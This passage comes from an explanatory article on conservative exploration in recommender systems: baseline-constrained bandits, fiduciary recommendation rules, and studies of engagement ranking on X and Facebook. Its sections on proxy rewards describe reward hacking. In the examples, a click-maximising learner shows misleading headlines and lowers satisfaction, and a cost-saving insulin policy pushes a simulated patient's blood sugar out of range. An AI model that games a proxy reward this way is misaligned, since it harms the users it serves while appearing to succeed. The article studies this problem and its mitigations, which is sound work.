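In the simulation, the baseline earned 6% less than the best policy. Across 100 runs, CUCRL2 always stayed within the limit. It followed the baseline at first, then mixed it with new policies, and finally behaved much like UCRL2, which broke the limit many times early on. Each run lasted 70,000 months, or more than 5,800 years, and demand followed the same pattern throughout. The tested version also re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which improves the results but isn't covered by the regret proof.

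The problem is much simpler when the system resets after a fixed number of steps, because a bad stretch can't affect the next one. The number of returns to the baseline then grows only logarithmically with time.

#### A version without a model of the states

A real service has far too many states for CUCRL2 to estimate what follows each one. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents COPTIMIST, which avoids this problem. It estimates what any other policy would earn by applying importance weighting, with a cap on the largest weights, to the recorded runs of all its earlier policies. Like Conservative UCB, it then proposes the policy with the highest upper bound and checks whether the sum of the lower bounds meets the minimum.

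In the most favourable case, COPTIMIST's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs, and the baseline constraint adds only a logarithmic term. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough that records from some are informative about others. It also requires every run to start from the same state, so COPTIMIST can account for harm within a run but not for a customer's annoyance that lasts into the next one.

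In a small grid world with a tolerance of 10%, COPTIMIST never broke the limit, although a model-based algorithm had lower regret. COPTIMIST also stayed within the limit when learning to drive a simulated car up a hill, which the model-based algorithm can't do. That test used a tolerance of 50%, and Daoudi and colleagues capped the confidence margins at 20 because the theoretical ones were too cautious. The baseline's reward was 17.

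Daoudi and colleagues then combined the idea with neural networks and tested it on three standard control tasks. These versions lack COPTIMIST's guarantee, and each result is an average of only three runs. On the two harder tasks, the learner was safe "most of the time", and the researchers had to tighten the limit to offset estimates that were still too high. None of the tests involved recommendations.

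### What recent algorithms assume about change

The speed at which rewards change limits what any learner can achieve, even without a baseline. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) measures this speed with a variation budget, which caps the total change in average rewards over the whole run. Even with a fixed budget, the worst-case regret over *T* visits is at least of order *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million visits, compared with 1,000 when rewards are stable and regret can be held to the order of *T*^(1/2). If the budget grows in proportion to *T*, so does the worst-case regret, and no algorithm can come close to the performance of the best choices in the long run.

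Recent work on conservative bandits mostly assumes that the reward function does not change. Lin and Moothedath, for example, use fixed reward weights, as does *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*.

Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, come closer with an algorithm that handles "context drifts" and holds every choice to a limit set relative to the baseline. It gives old data less weight and estimates the baseline's reward as it learns. But they assume that only the noise in the rewards changes over time, while each option's average stays the same. This assumption allows contexts to change at any speed, but it excludes the rise and fall in demand from the Zonlex example. They call this the main limitation of their work.

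In the simulations, the algorithm broke the limit only during an initial phase, while four standard algorithms kept breaking it. Those four had no mechanism for respecting a baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method would do against other conservative algorithms.

Das and colleagues suggest making the assumption realistic by running a control at every site and using the difference from it as the reward. This works if demand adds the same amount to every option's click rate. If demand multiplies click rates instead, the difference changes with demand. For example, a page with a 5.5% click rate beats a control with 5% by 0.5 points, but by only 0.25 points when lower demand halves both rates.

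In *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, Gulati, Wang and Au (2026) describe a learner that follows Thompson sampling on its full history until one option's results provide strong evidence of a change. Only then may it give recent data more weight. The method limits the probability of ever departing from the original algorithm when nothing has changed, rather than limiting lost reward. That probability, averaged over possible reward rates, is at most a chosen value.

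In one large set of simulations, waiting for evidence cut regret by 27.7% compared with adapting freely, but in another set, drawn from earlier studies, it raised regret by 8.2%. The method assumes no particular speed of change, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will detect a change, because the learner may rarely show an option that has improved and so never collect the evidence.

### When the service replaces the baseline

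A successful learner usually becomes the next baseline, so the standard changes with each replacement. If each new system may earn 5% less reward than the one before, the lowest permitted click rate falls from 5% to 4.75% after one replacement and to 3.87% after five. By then, the service could have lost 23% of its reward without ever breaking its rule. If demand grew by 29% over the same period, the click rate would still be 5%, so the loss would not appear in it.

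This is the worst case, because a service normally replaces a system only when it expects an improvement. If the total permitted loss over five replacements is 5%, each replacement may lose only about 1%. Measuring a 1% loss as reliably as a 5% loss takes about 24 times as much traffic.

The service can also keep the first system as a permanent standard, as Thomas and colleagues did in their digital-marketing experiment. Theocharous and colleagues describe the same method and also let the user raise the threshold to match the best policy so far. But a fixed threshold goes out of date when demand changes, so the service needs to keep running the first system on some visits.

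A frozen baseline becomes easier to beat each year, because the products it recommends sell out and its model misses new ones. If the service instead keeps retraining the baseline on current data, it trains on data that its successors helped generate, and the comparison has the same bias as any other test in which systems share data.

The chance of approving a bad policy also adds up with each replacement, as it does when a team tests several candidates at once. Theocharous and colleagues put the limit at *k*δ for *k* replacements. With a δ of 5%, the limit is 25% after five replacements and 100% after 20, at which point it guarantees nothing. A service could keep the total below 5% indefinitely by allowing 2.5% for the first replacement, 1.25% for the second and half the previous amount each time after that, but each test would then need more data than the last.

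An online learner also needs a rule for its exploration budget when the baseline changes. Suppose its click rate is 5.5% over a million visits, against a baseline of 5% with a tolerance of 5%. The minimum rate is then 4.75%, and the learner's budget is the 7,500 clicks it has above that minimum. If the service now makes the learner's policy the new baseline, the minimum rises to 5.23%. A learner that keeps its old budget could show pages that get no clicks on more than 140,000 visits before it broke the limit. If the service resets the budget to zero, the learner must again use the baseline on 19 visits for every trial of an untested page.

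## Harms that a comparison with the baseline misses

Suppose visitors to Zonlex's old page click 5% of the time. On a new page, the click rate rises to 5.25% among 90% of visitors and falls to 3% among the other 10%. Most people now click 5% more often, and the rest click 40% less often. The overall rate is 5.025%, or 0.5% higher. The new page passes any test of average reward, and a larger sample makes that result more certain.

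The loss is easy to detect if the smaller group is analyzed separately. At a 5% significance level, about 1,500 visits from that group to each page give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the rise in the overall rate would take about 12 million visits to each page.

Exploration can affect users unequally. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) studied recommenders that show more unfamiliar items for novelty and fairness. As exploration increased, the benefit to users levelled off, fluctuated or fell, and the effect varied substantially between users.

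A service can set a separate limit for each group, so that gains in one group can't make up for losses in another. To do this, the log must record each visitor's group as well as past rewards, and someone has to decide which groups matter. If the new page is hard to use with a screen reader and the log doesn't record who uses one, the service can't set a limit for those visitors. The service also needs enough data on each group, which takes longer to collect for small groups.

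### A guarantee for every user

Even within a group, a bandit algorithm gives some users poor recommendations so that later users get better ones. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that a recommender should act more like a fiduciary, such as a lawyer with a duty to act in each client's interest. Their rule compares each user's recommendation with a default, which is the option the user would choose without the system. For every user, it requires

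sum over all options *i* of *p*ᵢ × E[*X*ᵢ | *h*] ≥ E[*X*₁ | *h*].

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the system recommends option *i*, *X*ᵢ is that option's reward, option 1 is the default, and *h* is everything the system has learned so far. E[*X*ᵢ | *h*] is the expected reward of option *i* given *h*. The rule allows no expected shortfall from the default, and a surplus from earlier users can't offset one, so the learner has no exploration budget.

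In their example, the default has a reward between 0 and 30, option 2 between 0 and 20, and option 3 between 0 and 10, with every whole number in the range equally likely. Each option's reward is fixed and the same for everyone, so a single trial reveals it. The first user gets the default, and what happens next depends on its reward:

- If it is more than 10, the default beats the expected reward of both other options, and the system must recommend it forever. The chance of this is 65%. If the reward is 11, for example, option 2 has a 43% chance of being better, but nobody will ever find out.
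- If it is 5 or less, the system may try both other options.
- If it is 8, the system may recommend option 2, whose expected reward is 10, but not option 3 on its own, whose expected reward is 5. It can still draw at random between them, with a 60% chance of option 2 and a 40% chance of option 3, because the expected reward of the draw is 8.

Suppose this draw picks option 2, and its reward turns out to be 9. The system can then give the next user option 2 with 75% probability and option 3 with 25% probability, which again has an expected reward of 8. It repeats such draws until it has tried every option that could still be the best, then recommends the best one to everyone.

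The guarantee applies before the draw, so a user who then gets option 3 has an expected reward of 5, even though the default was known to give 8. A stricter version of the rule requires every option the system recommends to have an expected reward at least as high as the default's.

Both versions of the rule can greatly reduce rewards. Bahar and colleagues compare different systems' average rewards over a long run. With 30 options and rewards from 0 to 30, an unrestricted learner in some cases earns at least 19 times as much as the best system that follows the rule. But if the other options' rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and the default looks only slightly better, the unrestricted learner earns at most about 14% more. In some cases, the stricter version earns less than a sixth as much as the version with draws.

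The system also has to plan its draws carefully, because an untried option that looks good can offset the risk of one that looks bad. If the system tries the good-looking option alone and it disappoints, it can no longer offset that risk. The computing time of the original planning method at least doubles with each additional option. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, found a much faster rule, which pairs any option that looks better than the default with the most promising of those that look worse.

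For example, if the default earns 0 and two untried options have expected rewards of 2 and −1, the system picks the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This rule achieves the best possible long-run reward if the worse-looking options can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward.

Both papers assume that the system starts with the probability of each reward for options nobody has tried, which the baseline's logs don't contain. Their rule protects early visitors from serving as test subjects. But the papers also assume that an option is equally good for everyone, so the rule would not protect the 10% of Zonlex's visitors who do better with the old page. The per-visit limits described earlier can allow for such differences if the reward model captures them.

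### When clicks stop tracking satisfaction

A guarantee for every user still protects only the reward that the service records. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, social media platforms want to keep users entertained so that they stay longer and see more advertisements. But a ranking system can't choose the next post from the goal "entertain users" alone, so platforms use measurable substitutes, called *proxies*, such as clicks.

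A proxy can work well under the baseline and fail once a learner maximises it. Suppose a news site's old policy shows three types of story:

| Type of story | Share of displays | Click rate | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 49% | 2% | 2 |
| Good | 50% | 8% | 8 |
| Misleading headline | 1% | 12% | 1 |

Across the old policy's displays, click rate and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.94, so clicks look like an excellent measure of satisfaction. But a learner that maximises clicks will show only misleading headlines, which raises the click rate from 5.1% to 12% and lowers average satisfaction from 5 to 1. A conservative bandit would not prevent this, because each misleading headline adds to its exploration budget.

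*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and choices that occur under a baseline policy. In the paper, "reward hacking" occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. The news site's learner is reward hacking by this definition, although it easily beats the baseline on clicks.

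#### How staying close to the baseline helps

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain/σ_T ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain/σ_P − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the baseline, and σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the baseline. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the baseline. It is calculated by dividing each choice's new frequency by its old frequency, averaging these ratios over the new policy's choices, and subtracting 1.

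If the news site only moves 10% of its displays from dull stories to good ones, χ² is 0.04 and the click rate rises to 5.7%. By the formula, satisfaction must then rise by at least 0.4 points, and it actually rises by 0.6. If the site shows only misleading headlines, χ² is 99. By the formula, satisfaction could then fall by up to 4.1 points, and it actually falls by 4.0.

The guarantee requires two things that a log of clicks doesn't provide. The service must know *r*, so it has to measure satisfaction for at least a sample of the baseline's choices. The baseline must also have made every choice that the new policy makes, so the formula doesn't apply to new items.

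The safeguards in earlier sections don't necessarily keep a policy close in this sense. SPIBB copies the baseline where it has little data, but a log of a million displays would contain 10,000 misleading headlines. That is enough data to establish that they get clicks, so SPIBB could show them far more often.

#### When staying close is not enough

Small changes to individual choices can add up if each choice affects what happens next. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The true reward was the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices similar to the baseline's, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

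One recommendation is to penalise differences from the baseline in the situations a policy leads to, as well as in its choices. In an insulin simulation, the baseline's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and a policy trained on the proxy reward alone scored −599.0. Adding a χ² penalty on differences in choices raised the score to −74.8, slightly below the baseline. When the penalty also covered the resulting situations, the score rose to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

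These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers could identify because the simulator provides the true reward. A service without a measure of satisfaction couldn't choose the strength this way. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent if recommendations don't affect later visits, but can differ if recommendations change people's habits.

### A baseline that already does harm

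A policy that stays close to the baseline also keeps most of its faults. Twitter, now X, is a well-studied example. Its engagement-based ranking chooses posts that it predicts a user will reply to, repost or otherwise react to. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows.

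In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the first ten from each user's chronological feed. Each user then rated both sets of posts, mixed in random order, so the study compared the two feeds for the same person. The table gives the differences between the feeds, measured in standard deviations.

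| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Users wanted the political posts in the engagement-based feed less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Milli and colleagues note that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking in Twitter's own A/B tests. If Twitter used that ranking as its baseline and time spent as its reward, a safeguard would count a move towards the chronological feed as a loss.

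*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why engagement can be a poor proxy here. The researchers asked 715 US users which values mattered to them, such as tradition or caring for others, and identified the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the average correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, a difference that the overall average does not show.

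Replies may be part of the reason, because people often reply in order to disagree. Among Democrats, the correlation with their own values was 0.25 for the posts they marked as favourites and −0.07 for those they replied to. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

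#### Does the ranking change what people think?

Milli and colleagues measured how readers felt immediately after each post, and those feelings may not last. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarization or other key attitudes.

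In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the roughly 1,200 who had started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those who had been using it. Neither change altered affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

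The difference may arise because people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Switching to the algorithm made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but switching it off did not lead people to stop following such accounts. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who don't. If the effect persists, an experiment that only switches the algorithm off will underestimate the algorithm's influence, and returning to an earlier ranking will not restore people's earlier opinions.

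### Changing the reward or adding a limit

A service can replace or supplement clicks with users' own judgments of what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from each user's roughly 20 posts, the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool may have contributed to this result, since engagement-based ranking had chosen about half of the posts in it.

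Survey answers are also much rarer than clicks. If people answer a question on one visit in 100, a million visits produce only 10,000 answers, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers, which adds another source of error.

The alternative is to keep the existing reward and add a separate limit on harm, much like a guardrail metric. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a related idea on 1,256 X users over ten days. Moving posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party, and showing more of these posts had the opposite effect. Neither change significantly affected how often people reposted or favourited posts.

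In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Over six months, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. As part of that measure, the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

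Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being didn't change. The same kind of ranking could therefore raise or lower a platform's recorded reward, and it reduced polarization only slightly in either case.

To enforce a limit on harm, a service must measure the harm and decide how much to allow. Stray and colleagues used language models to classify posts, and a service would have to check such labels against human judgment. If it sets the limit at the baseline's current level, it will approve any ranking that is no more divisive than the present one, even if the present one is very divisive.

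Past recommendations also influence a chronological feed, which may seem a more neutral standard. Gauthier and colleagues studied X users who had started with the chronological feed, comparing those who spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed with those who didn't switch. The chronological feeds of those who switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, because these users had changed which accounts they followed.
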